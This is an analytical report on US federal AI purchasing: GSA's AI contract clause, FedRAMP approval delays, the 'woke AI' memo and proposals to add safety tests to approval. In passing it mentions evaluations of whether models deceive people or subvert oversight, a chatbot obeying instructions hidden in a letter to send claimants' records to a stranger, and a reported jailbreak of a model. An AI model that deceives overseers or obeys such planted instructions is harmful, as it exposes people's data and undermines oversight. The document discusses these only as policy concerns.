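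There is a reasonable case for contract terms that limit a supplier's power to restrict how the government uses its tools. An agency that plans its work around a tool doesn't want the supplier to change the rules halfway through, and elected governments are supposed to decide what governments may do. But the law is often slow to deal with new technology, and a supplier's refusal may be the only check in place at the time. Both sides should agree that such a term sorts vendors by the uses they will permit, which FedRAMP assessors don't examine.

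The clause has since changed a good deal. GSA first circulated a version in January 2026 and opened a formal comment period on 17 June, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). GSA received more than 75 comments, and several large companies thought the June draft would shut suppliers out. Nvidia pointed out that the publisher of a free, downloadable model has no contract with the government and couldn't comply with duties passed down to it. Palantir objected that a platform would be responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

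GSA announced the final text on 28 September as a class deviation, a standing exception to its normal purchasing rules that it can use before a formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October, according to Inside Government Contracts, a legal blog. GSA planned to add it to the schedule in November and had set no date for the formal rule. The final clause covers only AI the government is buying, and it relieves fully open models of the rules on foreign control. Models released with their weights but not their training data get no such relief, so many of the cheaper downloadable models still face a barrier unrelated to their security or quality. Duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data.

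The clause still overrides the vendor's policies and terms of service where they conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. It is less clear whether the final clause keeps the licence for any lawful purpose. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, covers the main changes, including those on ideological bias, open models and liability, but does not mention the licence. Because GSA softened much else, the March wording is better evidence of what officials wanted than of what vendors now sign.

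Under the final text, the government may run its own automated tests of a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend the model at any time. An agency could therefore, in principle, use its powers under the contract to drop an approved model for behaving badly. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the final version a better balance but said that it still leaves some room for an official "to attempt to force the hand of a vendor", according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*.

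### Trials without full approval

Agencies can try some products before they authorize them for ordinary work, which gives newcomers a way to build demand. GSA's USAi site, which opened in August 2025, lets agencies test several companies' models for free. GovWin IQ reported in May 2026 that fifteen agencies were piloting it, more were waiting, and GSA planned to start charging in the 2027 budget year. The Defense Department can also grant an interim authorization to test, which lets a system run temporarily, for testing only.

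These exceptions are narrow, because calling a project a pilot does not exempt it from authorization. Informal use may matter more. In a Thomson Reuters survey that FedScoop cited, 27 percent of government professionals said they used AI tools that their organization had not approved. People who already rely on a tool at home or secretly at work are likely to ask their organization for it, and that demand does not depend on accreditation.

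### What a cheap offer can't do

Those who think accreditation is decisive can reasonably reply that a $1 price helps a vendor only if agencies are able to use its product. Microsoft gave its free upgrade to customers who were already running Microsoft software, and Google's OneGov offer comes with cloud products that already hold FedRAMP High authorization. A new company could offer its model for free and still wait a year for an official to accept the security risk.

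GSA's own behaviour supports the view that accreditation matters. Sources told FedScoop in August 2025 that the cheap deals appeared to be meant to push agencies into authorizing the tools faster, and that GSA was considering a FedRAMP fast track for the companies taking part. GSA would not have needed to speed up approvals if a low price were enough. But the same report also supports the opposing view, because under such a fast track a company could get through security review sooner by making GSA a good offer. Probably neither view is entirely right. Contracts and political favour seem to affect who gets approved quickly, and approval then limits what agencies can do with the deal.

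Several of the most commonly cited facts fit both views equally well. A few large companies supply most of the AI that agencies can easily order, which could be because small firms can't pay for compliance or because they can't afford to sell at $1. Agencies may renew a product because approval let it get there first or because it was free. Microsoft's upgrades locked in customers through price, but earlier approvals had helped it win those customers.

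The two views could be tested on products that had either FedRAMP approval or a low price and political backing, but not both. ChatGPT Enterprise is the most promising case, because OpenAI offered it to the whole executive branch for $1 about eight months before it announced FedRAMP approval in April 2026. If agencies used it widely on official data during those months, relying on their own authorizations, then price and political backing were enough. If most of them ordered it but waited until April 2026 to turn it on, approval was the constraint. Monthly use by agency, compared with the date of each agency's own authorization to operate (ATO), could settle this, but orders and staff numbers for all the products combined can't.

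## Whether approval should test safety as well as security: the arguments

An agency cannot learn how a model behaves from its $1 price or its security approval. Some people want officials to find this out before they approve a system, while others want approval to remain a security check. There is also support for testing each model once, before any agency buys it, and letting agencies consult the result.

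### The case for a safety condition

In 2024 Michael Boyce, director of the AI Corps at the Department of Homeland Security, proposed that generative AI tools across the government go through a risk evaluation like FedRAMP's. OMB's rules for agency AI did not provide for one, according to CDO Magazine (2024). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), went further in a May 2026 letter to President Trump, asking the government to award federal contracts only after a developer had completed an evaluation based on NIST methods and received approval for release. The evaluation would test whether a model could hack or help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and possibly also whether it would deceive people or try to subvert human oversight.

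Approval is an attractive point for a safety test because every system holding official data needs an ATO, whether the agency bought the model directly, calls it through a cloud or got it for $1 from a reseller. A test there would miss only the tools that staff use without permission. Carson's version, which attaches the test to contracts, would also miss free downloadable models, because an agency can install one without a contract with its developer.

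The government is also a very large customer. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes how the government often makes compliance with a policy a condition of winning contracts, with cybersecurity as a precedent. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) counts procurement among the market forces that could reward careful developers, but doesn't claim that these forces are enough alone.

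But vendors can choose not to sell to the government, or build a special version for it. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told FedScoop that many start-ups probably ignore the government because it is too hard to navigate, too slow and too opaque. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expects government terms to affect consumer systems too, since companies may not want to maintain separate ones, according to NOTUS's *Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*. FedRAMP's history suggests otherwise. Its security rules led companies to make separate government products, so a safety condition would probably affect the systems civil servants use more than those the public uses.

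The strongest argument for testing safety is probably about responsibility. The official who signs an ATO for the benefits office's chatbot also accepts the risk that it will mislead a claimant about her right of appeal. An official whose file covers encryption in detail but not wrong answers doesn't know what risk she is accepting. The usual reply is that agencies should judge safety themselves, separately from security, because they know what they want the tool to do. That is reasonable if the agency has people who can test a model, but a small agency may not.

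### The case for leaving approval alone

FedRAMP's draft *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) limited approval to security, meaning the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data, and left agencies to judge the quality of the products they buy.

The same draft included an experiment with model testing that went badly. FedRAMP wanted to move some generative AI services near the front of its queue. To qualify, a vendor would have had to report a score in the top quarter of the leaderboard for an outside benchmark, a standard set of test questions. The benchmarks measured skill, not safety, and FedRAMP meant to use them only to sort the queue. Even so, by June 2024 it had dropped them and asked instead for links to model cards, the documents in which developers describe their own models.

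FedRAMP conceded that benchmarks would quickly become outdated, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP Finalizes Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework*. Commenters also asked how the scores related to agencies' different uses, as Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes ‘fast pass’ approval process for AI tools* reported. The draft also listed HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, as a test of scientific reasoning, a more basic mistake of the kind a security office without AI specialists will make.

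Supporters of a safety test can answer that a pass-or-fail question need not become outdated the way a leaderboard does as rival systems improve. Whether a chatbot follows instructions in a letter to send claimants' records to a stranger will matter as much in 2030 as it does now. Attackers' methods will change, though, so someone would have to keep updating the test.

The other worry is delay. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents federal contractors, warned that needlessly burdensome requirements drive companies out and leave the government less secure. The group was writing about contract terms, but its point applies to any new requirement.

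The earlier calculation shows when a new hurdle would help incumbents. In that example the agency moves to a better tool if its approval comes less than 16 months after the first one's. Suppose the rival would take 12 months, and a safety test adds five. The delay is now 17 months and

(10 − 8) × (36 − 17) = 38

which is less than the 40 it costs to move, so the agency stays. But this happens only if the first tool escaped the test. If both have to take it, both arrive five months later and the gap between them is still 12. The agency waits longer for any tool at all, which is a real cost, but the first vendor gains nothing from it. What would entrench the early vendors is a rule that exempts products already in use.

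Carson would exempt small firms, such as a start-up with one interested agency, from his test. The test would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI.

### The "woke AI" memo

Opponents of a safety condition also fear that officials would use it to enforce their politics. The Trump administration has already set conditions on how models behave, though it attached them to purchasing rather than security approval.

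President Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, in July 2025. The administration argued that the government should hesitate to regulate models on the private market but, as a buyer, is obliged not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. One of its examples was a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people while doing so for people of other races. A buyer is entitled to want a tool that answers factual questions truthfully, and most of the administration's critics would want one too.

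In December 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, turned the order into instructions in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Under its first principle, "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under its second, "ideological neutrality", a model must not manipulate its answers in favour of a dogma, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

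An agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, user guides and a way to report bad outputs. It may also ask what the safety filters block, how the model did on bias tests and what the developer changed to satisfy foreign regulators. The contract must let the agency terminate it if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo does not bind national security systems, including the Pentagon's classified networks, and it expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

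Some critics found this too weak. An article in Lawfare objected that vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts are effectively exempt. Agencies have to amend those contracts only where practicable, at the latest before extending them. This kind of exemption favours incumbents. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* called the guidance the most significant federal regulation of AI so far, but noted that it doesn't prohibit any particular model.

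Most of the opposition came when GSA wrote the principles into its draft contract clause. The March 2026 version gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a forbidden dogma. The June version dropped the example, but it required neutrality outright and let the government run unannounced tests with benchmarks it need not disclose in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. A contractor that failed could lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system.

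NOTUS reported that the Business Software Alliance called the clause "infeasible" because models are probabilistic and "nonpartisan" is too vague a standard to build to. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, added in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most of its members integrate or use other companies' models and can't guarantee that those models are neutral. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three allies warned that undefined standards would let officials decide for themselves who complied, and could push developers to alter models to suit an administration.

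Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a right-wing think tank, didn't believe the companies. He told NOTUS that they "totally understand what the contract means" and that the government was laying out ground rules in advance. He asked whether an AI would give him the same information as a textbook. That test works better for settled facts, such as the boiling point of water, than for questions on which textbooks disagree, such as the causes of a war. Thayer accepted that the government had more work to do on enforcing neutrality.

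GSA removed most of the language from the final clause, which now requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it showed how unworkable the requirement had been, both technically and contractually. The government can still run its own safety and bias tests, which may also cover "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation wants models tested for bias, but objects that nobody can say what ideological content means and that officials could use the phrase to turn away vendors whose content they dislike.

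This is decent evidence for the fear that testing safety would bring politics into approval. Little more than a year after the order, one sentence of a contract clause mentioned both safety and ideology. But public comments got much of the language removed, and politics has entered approval even without safety tests. The White House got Grok back onto the schedule, and the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, without any published test of either company's model. A published test with a fixed pass mark might leave officials less room for political decisions than they have now.

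A lot depends on what the test measures. Two testers who vote differently should agree on whether a model gave working instructions for a nerve agent, but they may well disagree on whether it favoured a dogma. Carson's letter proposes further protections, such as a public catalogue of test methods and findings, audits by GAO, and recusal for reviewers from any agency in a dispute with the developer. GSA's undisclosed benchmarks would not have met the catalogue requirement. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had expressed "grave concerns" about GSA's March draft in its *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), so it is possible to want a safety condition without supporting GSA's version.

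### Testing each model once

Claude reaches agencies through Amazon, Google and Palantir. If each authorization had to include a safety test, assessors could test the same model three times, and again at every agency. It would be cheaper to test the model once and publish the result for any buyer to use.

Several proposals in Congress would separate testing from purchasing. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Energy Department before putting them on the market, with steep daily fines for violators, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), includes sections on CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and on audits by independent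 organizations. These proposals would affect private customers as well as agencies.

Mingyan Liu's proposal, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is closer to FedRAMP. Liu wants to change the classified testing of models' hacking ability that President Trump ordered in June 2026, under which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. Unlike most FedRAMP assessors, the centres take no money from the developers they would assess. Liu admits that an extra assessor takes time but thinks the delay would be manageable, since the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and trained staff.

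An agency could ignore a result it is only invited to consult, but an official who approves a system despite a bad test report on file has to answer for that decision. Secrecy is a harder problem. A benefits office can't consult a classified report, and James Görgen, a Brazilian government adviser, points out that evaluations by intelligence agencies are normally secret (Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). A shared result is useful to most agencies only if someone publishes at least a summary.

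The test would also cover the model alone, but an office would add its own instructions, documents and connections. So the office would still have to do some testing, such as running a few hundred old claims through the chatbot and checking the letters it writes. Agencies already divide security work with their cloud hosts, and dividing safety testing the same way seems the most practical option.

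### The comparison with drugs

On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an order under which AI models that might create vulnerabilities would be released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Officials were still reacting to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model at the time, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). GovWin IQ told contractors that such an order would add a formal pre-deployment evaluation to federal AI buying. The industry and others in the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and the order that Trump signed in June made testing voluntary.

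Parts of the comparison with drug approval work well. A patient can't tell whether a pill is safe by looking at it, and a benefits office is in much the same position with a chatbot. The seller knows more than the buyer, so it makes sense for one expert body to examine the product for everyone. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for stated conditions, with doses and warnings, and a doctor decides whether to prescribe it. The authorizing official's job is similar to the doctor's, and a label listing a model's known weaknesses would help her do it.

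A drug's molecule stays the same after the trial, but developers change their models all the time. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic shut down its Claude Fable model for weeks after the government restricted access to it. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that the model came back with new guardrails and handed more requests to weaker models. A test of the original would have revealed little about how the returned version behaved. GSA's final clause gives a contractor seven days to report a change that materially weakens a model's guardrails, so an agency might use the altered model for a week before hearing about it. FedRAMP handles the same problem in cloud software through monthly reports and yearly reassessment, which is a better pattern for models than a one-time licence.

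A drug's risk also depends on its use, but doctors mostly prescribe each drug for a few conditions, which trials can cover. The same AI model may draft letters and rewrite a payments database. A single finding that the model is "safe" would mean little across both uses, because a wrong sentence in a letter can mislead one claimant, while a wrong command in the database could stop everyone's payments.

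The legal basis also differs. Congress created the FDA, the public can comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. Görgen notes that the testing system taking shape in Washington had none of this. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute dislikes FDA-style approval for AI, but he argues that the White House's informal process is worse because the FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks. Görgen and Londoño want very different things, so they are probably right where they agree on what is missing.

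### Where the disagreement is about facts

People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether security approval already favours safer models. The entry requirements for FedRAMP's AI fast track, which included single sign-on and separation of customer data, did not cover how a model behaves. Approval might still favour safer models by accident, if the companies that can afford the paperwork also spend more on safety. In that case, a safety condition would add cost and change few decisions. If there is no such link, people who want to leave approval unchanged need to explain who else will check safety.

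It is also unclear whether tests predict how a model behaves in use. Anthropic said that it had tested Fable with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. Then another company reported a jailbreak, a way to get the model to break its rules, and the government imposed its restrictions. The tests may have missed something serious, or officials may have overreacted to a flaw that the testers had thought tolerable. Londoño says the government published no expert evaluation, so outsiders can't tell which. If tests predict little, a shared report is no more useful than a pass mark, and agencies would do better to monitor systems closely once they are running.

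Delay is the easiest of these to measure. The Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reports that the June order allows the government up to a month with a model before release. FedRAMP is usually said to take 12 to 18 months. A month-long test that ran alongside the security review would add nothing to the wait. But it would add a lot if testers had to start again after every update, because a developer that changes its model every few weeks would never finish testing.

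## How long approval takes and which AI vendors passed when

The usual estimate of 12 to 18 months for FedRAMP approval comes from the software industry, but in October 2024 FedRAMP itself expected the whole process to take a new vendor two to three years, if the vendor could find a sponsor at all. FedRAMP's final review alone was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two.

Delays that long could well determine which AI products agencies use, but only if some vendors wait much longer than others. The time between the first AI company's approval and the next ones therefore matters more than the average wait.

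### A two-year queue

FedRAMP (2025) counted fewer than 350 approved cloud services in July 2024, after about ten years of work. It had averaged under 50 a year for the previous five years, and more than 75 services that agencies had already authorized were waiting for its review. The backlog soon grew to nearly 90, while FedRAMP planned to finish only 50 approvals in the year ahead. At that pace, the last service in line would have waited

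90 ÷ 50 × 12 ≈ 22 months

which is close to the longest waits FedRAMP reported. Most of the delay at this stage was probably time in a queue, when nobody was looking at the product.

GAO found delays earlier in the process too. One vendor heard nothing from the Joint Authorization Board for several months after submitting its package. Another lost time whenever an agency's authorizing official left and a new one had to learn the case. Four of the six agencies GAO questioned said vendors arrived unprepared, and five said they themselves lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor a service. GAO questioned only those six agencies and 13 vendors, and it warned that their experience doesn't represent everyone's.

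GAO's cost figures are rough as well. Agencies' estimates of the cost of sponsoring one service ranged from about $12,000 to $706,000, partly because they counted different things. OMB had never told them what to count, so it couldn't tell whether approval was getting cheaper. That also makes it hard to show later whether a reform saved money.

Of the 23 agencies that reported to OMB on their cloud use for late 2022, nine said they were using services without FedRAMP approval. GAO blamed OMB for not checking. The approval requirement was evidently not strictly enforced, at least for ordinary software.

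The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, complained in December 2023 that a significant change to an approved product took another 4 to 12 months to clear. For a company that replaces its AI model several times a year, these delays may matter more than the wait for the first approval. FedRAMP has since begun letting vendors notify their government customers of most changes instead of asking permission.

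### What the reform changed

Young (2024), then OMB's director, wanted agencies to have "many thousands" of cloud services to choose from. Her memo M-24-15, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, created an approval that FedRAMP's director signs without a sponsor, for products that several agencies could reasonably be expected to use. She also told FedRAMP to stop pushing companies to build separate government versions.

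The memo requires an agency to presume that the security assessment in an existing approval package is adequate for its own authorization at the same level or below. The agency can overcome this presumption if it has a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the package "wholly or substantially deficient", and it must document why if it does extra work. Because an agency needs a reason to reject the evidence, Green and Hahm's argument that FedRAMP centralizes judgements about risk is stronger than the rules on separate signatures suggest.

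FedRAMP cleared its backlog by putting nearly its whole staff on the queue in December 2024. Its board also changed the purpose of the final review, so that reviewers checked whether agencies had the information to judge a risk instead of trying to eliminate every risk themselves. By April 2025 the queue was down to 25 packages, according to FedRAMP (2025). The programme lost 26 contracted reviewers and four federal staff that month. By July the typical review took under five weeks.

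GSA (2025) announced that the time for authorizations had fallen from over a year to about five weeks. The five weeks cover only FedRAMP's own review. Clearing FedRAMP's queue did not shorten the work that vendors, assessors and sponsors do before that review.

FedRAMP approved 144 services in the 2025 budget year, about three times its earlier yearly average. The old route, Rev5, accounted for 131 of them, so most of the early improvement came from a burst of staff time and a lighter final review, and very little from the new automated method that gets most of the attention.

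### How FedRAMP 20x works

FedRAMP 20x replaces most of the written security plan with Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service should be able to do. The vendor builds automated tests that check its live systems against these indicators and supplies the results in a form that an agency's software can read.

Suppose one indicator is that every administrator logs in with a second factor, such as a hardware key. An old-style security plan would describe the policy, and the assessor might check a sample of accounts. Under 20x, a script could pull the full list of administrator accounts from the login system, record a failure if any lack a second factor, and run again the next day. The assessor then spends less time on the accounts and more on the script, since a badly written script can pass every account.

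GSA and FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025 and piloted it first on Low-impact services. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes a pilot that anyone could enter without a sponsor. It drew 26 complete submissions between May and August, and FedRAMP had finished reviewing only 13 by the end of September, just before a six-week government shutdown. The recap describes some submissions as excellent and others as "terribly confusing". The largest group came from makers of compliance software, who presumably understood the new rules better than most.

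FedRAMP limited its second pilot, at Moderate, to vendors that had passed the first pilot, AI services on a priority list, and a few kinds of security and compliance tool. It capped the first group at three and approved it on 6 March 2026 (FedRAMP 2026). FedRAMP found that reviews went faster when the vendor had defined what counted as a failure and the assessor had read the test code. Assessors liked the process but weren't sure how deeply to test.

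20x opened to everyone through the Consolidated Rules for 2026, a single rulebook for both routes. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives 3 August 2026 as the opening date for Class A and 31 August for Classes B and C. The rules become mandatory for all vendors, including those with old approvals, on 1 January 2027.

Class A may prove the most useful change for a small company. A vendor can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent security audit that many commercial software firms already have. Once a federal customer starts using the product, the vendor has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher, according to FedRAMP (2026). This partly addresses Irina Denisenko's objection to the up-front cost, because a firm can find a customer first and do most of the work afterwards. It still has to persuade an agency to use a product with an entry-level certification.

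### The fast track for chatbots

On 12 August 2025 the CIO Council wrote to FedRAMP's board to ask "urgently" for priority for conversational AI that federal workers would use every day, according to GSA. FedRAMP's rules took effect six days later. FedRAMP (2025) set five conditions, and a service had to meet all of them:

1. It must have the features a large organization needs to manage its users, namely single sign-on, automatic creation and removal of accounts, permissions by role and real-time analytics.
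2. It must keep each customer's data separate, and nothing a model learns from that data may leave the customer's environment without permission.
3. It must show demand from at least five of the 24 largest agencies, or have a specific recommendation from the CIO Council.
4. It must be available on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule.
5. It must be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

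Chosen companies also got extra help from FedRAMP before submitting and could submit outside the pilot's normal window. GSA warned that the effort would affect the timelines of FedRAMP's other projects.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first product added to the list, on 2 September 2025. It met the third condition in two ways, with a CIO Council recommendation and demand from more than five large agencies. This is unsurprising because FedScoop had found ChatGPT at the National Institutes of Health, the Treasury and NASA in the spring of 2025, and GSA had offered it to every agency for $1 twelve days before the rules took effect.

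The five-agency condition favours products that agencies already use. A start-up will struggle to show that five agencies want a chatbot their staff have never tried. A recommendation from the CIO Council gives a lesser-known product another way to qualify, but the council's members are unlikely to recommend something they haven't heard of.

FedRAMP had a reason for the condition. It could review only half of its first pilot's submissions on time, and approving a product that five departments want prevents more duplicated work than approving one that a single office wants. It asked for demand, not use, and didn't say what would prove it, so letters of interest might have been enough. Still, a company with a sales team in Washington can collect five letters sooner than one without.

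The track also covered only conversational tools for routine use, so a specialist model for reading satellite images couldn't qualify, even if many agencies wanted it. FedRAMP's earlier priority scheme was a little broader because it included code generators as well as chat interfaces, according to LexBlog (2024). FedRAMP took that scheme down in January 2025, seven months after finishing it, under President Trump's order rescinding Biden-era policies. A company that had planned its federal work around the earlier scheme would have had to start again under the new track.

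The fast track was slower than FedRAMP had planned. ChatGPT was due to reach Low by early November 2025, but the government shutdown ran until the middle of that month. OpenAI announced approval at Moderate on 27 April 2026, nearly eight months after ChatGPT joined the list. That was still much less than 12 to 18 months, and Moderate covers far more government work than Low. OpenAI credits close collaboration with FedRAMP's team. A vendor without that priority would probably have got less of the team's time.

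### The dates for AI

The first approvals of large AI models came through companies that already had approved clouds. Microsoft (2023) announced that OpenAI's models had been added to the existing High approval of its commercial cloud, so the Joint Authorization Board did not have to approve a new cloud. A year later, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI, including GPT-4o, Approved as a Service* (2024) announced that the same service had reached the company's government-only cloud.

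Approvals for classified work followed. Microsoft (2025) announced that Azure OpenAI Service could run in its Top Secret cloud, and *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025) added Secret, the last remaining level. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models get FedRAMP High and DoD IL-4/5 approval* (2025) covered Claude and Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, and AWS (2026) added models from OpenAI and Nvidia.

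*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) contains the most recent count for products that AI companies run themselves.

| Announced | Product | Route | Level | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Aug 2023 | OpenAI models, including GPT-4 | Microsoft's commercial cloud | High | Microsoft |
| 12 Aug 2024 | OpenAI models, including GPT-4o | Microsoft's government cloud | High | Microsoft |
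| By 3 Sept 2024 | The same | The same | IL4, IL5 | Microsoft |
| 16 Jan 2025 | OpenAI models | Microsoft's Top Secret cloud | Top Secret | Microsoft |
| 16 Apr 2025 | OpenAI models | Microsoft's Secret cloud | IL6 | Microsoft |
| 23 May 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 | Amazon's government cloud | High, IL4, IL5 | AWS |
| 27 Apr 2026 | ChatGPT Enterprise and programming interface | Own approval, 20x pilot | Moderate (Class C) | OpenAI |
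| June 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.4, Nvidia Nemotron | Amazon's government cloud | High, IL4, IL5 | AWS |
| Listed by 3 Nov 2026 | Gemini for Government | Own approval, 20x pilot | Low (Class B) | Will |
| About 2 Nov 2026 | Perplexity Enterprise and programming interface | Own approval, full 20x | Moderate (Class C) | Will |
| Pending on 3 Nov 2026 | Anthropic's own service | Own approval, 20x | None yet | Will |

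Most of these dates are when companies announced an approval, which can be some time after it was granted. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), for instance, came out 19 days after Amazon announced the same approvals.

On government-only clouds, OpenAI's models received High approval 284 days (about nine months) before Claude and Llama. At IL5, their lead was at least 262 days. Measured from the 2023 approval on Microsoft's commercial cloud, their lead at High was nearly 22 months.

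In the earlier example, the agency stayed with the first tool if the better one arrived more than 16 months later. By that rough measure, OpenAI's 22-month lead would have been decisive for an agency willing to put High data in Microsoft's commercial cloud in 2023. Its nine-month lead would have mattered much less to an agency that waited for the government cloud.

Microsoft may not have been first. Virtualization Review's *Azure OpenAI (GPT-4o) Chases Other Cloud AI Services with Federal Security Approval* (2024) described Microsoft as catching up with Amazon and Google in August 2024. That may be true of their AI platforms in general, but Amazon didn't announce approval for these Claude and Llama models in its government region until May 2025.

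Agencies also waited longer for some models than for others. Microsoft announced approval of OpenAI's GPT-4o about three months after its May 2024 release, while Amazon announced approval of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 months after its June 2024 release. A model's availability in a government region doesn't establish that it has been approved. In June 2026, AWS announced that Claude Opus 4.8 was "available" in its government region and separately listed the models that had received High and IL5 approval.

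OpenAI's models became available on Amazon's government cloud about 22 months after they became available on Microsoft's. Security review probably explains little of that gap, because for much of the period OpenAI's contract with Microsoft restricted the sale of its models through other clouds. An agency that had built its systems on Amazon's cloud and wanted GPT-4 was mainly waiting for OpenAI and Microsoft to change their contract.

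Early approval for classified data may not have led to early classified use. Microsoft had approval to run OpenAI's models on Top Secret data in January 2025 and on Secret data that April. Yet Fortune reported that Claude, which the Pentagon has since barred from its contracts, had been the only model authorized in classified settings until early 2026. Taken literally, these accounts contradict each other. Most likely, OpenAI's models were approved as part of a cloud service, while Claude was the model that officials had actually authorized in a working system. If so, OpenAI's models had approval for about a year without much classified use.

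### Borrowed approval and a company's own

FedScoop found that none of the prominent generative AI start-ups appeared in the FedRAMP Marketplace in early 2025, although agencies were already using ChatGPT and Claude through partners. A count of only the companies with their own approval would have missed this use.

An AI company's own approval takes much longer than approval through a host such as Microsoft or Amazon, so an agency that only wants the model can use it much sooner that way. OpenAI got its own approval nearly 33 months after its models were first approved through Microsoft. Anthropic was still waiting for its own 17 months after Amazon announced Claude's approval, though it has also had the Palantir platform as a route to government customers. AI companies want their own approval partly to sell their own products, with the latest features, without sharing the customer with a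 host.

Perplexity's approval came about six months after ChatGPT's. Both can claim to be first, since ChatGPT holds a pilot certification and Perplexity is the first to meet the full 2026 rules at Class C. Perplexity is far smaller than Google, whose Gemini for Government had only a Class B pilot certification at that point, which is some evidence that 20x doesn't only favour the richest firms. However, Perplexity was already established enough to have a OneGov deal, and its certification covers use by GSA and the Department of Agriculture.

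Smaller model developers have gained approval through the large cloud providers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* list includes FedRAMP-approved models from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, as well as nine from Anthropic. The smaller developers needed Amazon to choose their models, but they did not need a sponsor.

Small software companies that build products on top of these models can rent space on an approved platform, as Knox Systems' customers do. Fewer platforms are approved at High, so a start-up whose first customer handles law enforcement data has few hosts to choose from. Project Hosts, another such platform, announced that its High approval put it in a "relatively small group". The company sells access to High and has reason to stress how scarce it is, but moving up one level from Moderate took it a decade, which is a long time.

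### Where things stood in November 2026

FedRAMP had granted 34 or so certifications under 20x by 3 November 2026, according to Will's count:

| Class | Nearest old level | Full certifications | Pilot certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry level) | 7 | 0 |
| B | Low | 0 | 12 |
| C | Moderate | 1 | About 14 |
| D | High | 0 | 0 |

Nearly 100 more products had started the process, up from about 30 at the end of July. About 500 services had approval by September 2025, almost all through the old route. At the 2025 pace of 144 approvals a year, FedRAMP would need another ten years to reach even 2,000, so the goal of "many thousands" depends on 20x growing a great deal.

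FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot-certified products widely but admits that it lacks the data to show this. In July 2026 it stopped publishing how many agencies reuse each approval, which had been one of the few ways for outsiders to see whether agencies concentrate on the products approved first. GAO had earlier been able to report that in April 2023 the 24 largest agencies held 1,478 authorizations across about 300 approved services, an average of about five per service.

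The reform helped more cloud services win approval, mainly by clearing the old queue, and Class A and the end of the sponsor rule should help more do so. For AI chatbots, its larger effect was to change the order of review. At least 13 companies with complete submissions in the first pilot were still waiting for a review when FedRAMP put ChatGPT on its priority list. The Moderate pilot then admitted the priority AI services and excluded companies that had not passed the first round. OpenAI would probably have won approval eventually under any system, but the fast track got it approved about six months before the first company under the open rules. During those months, its main rivals could reach agencies at Moderate only through a host or the old route.

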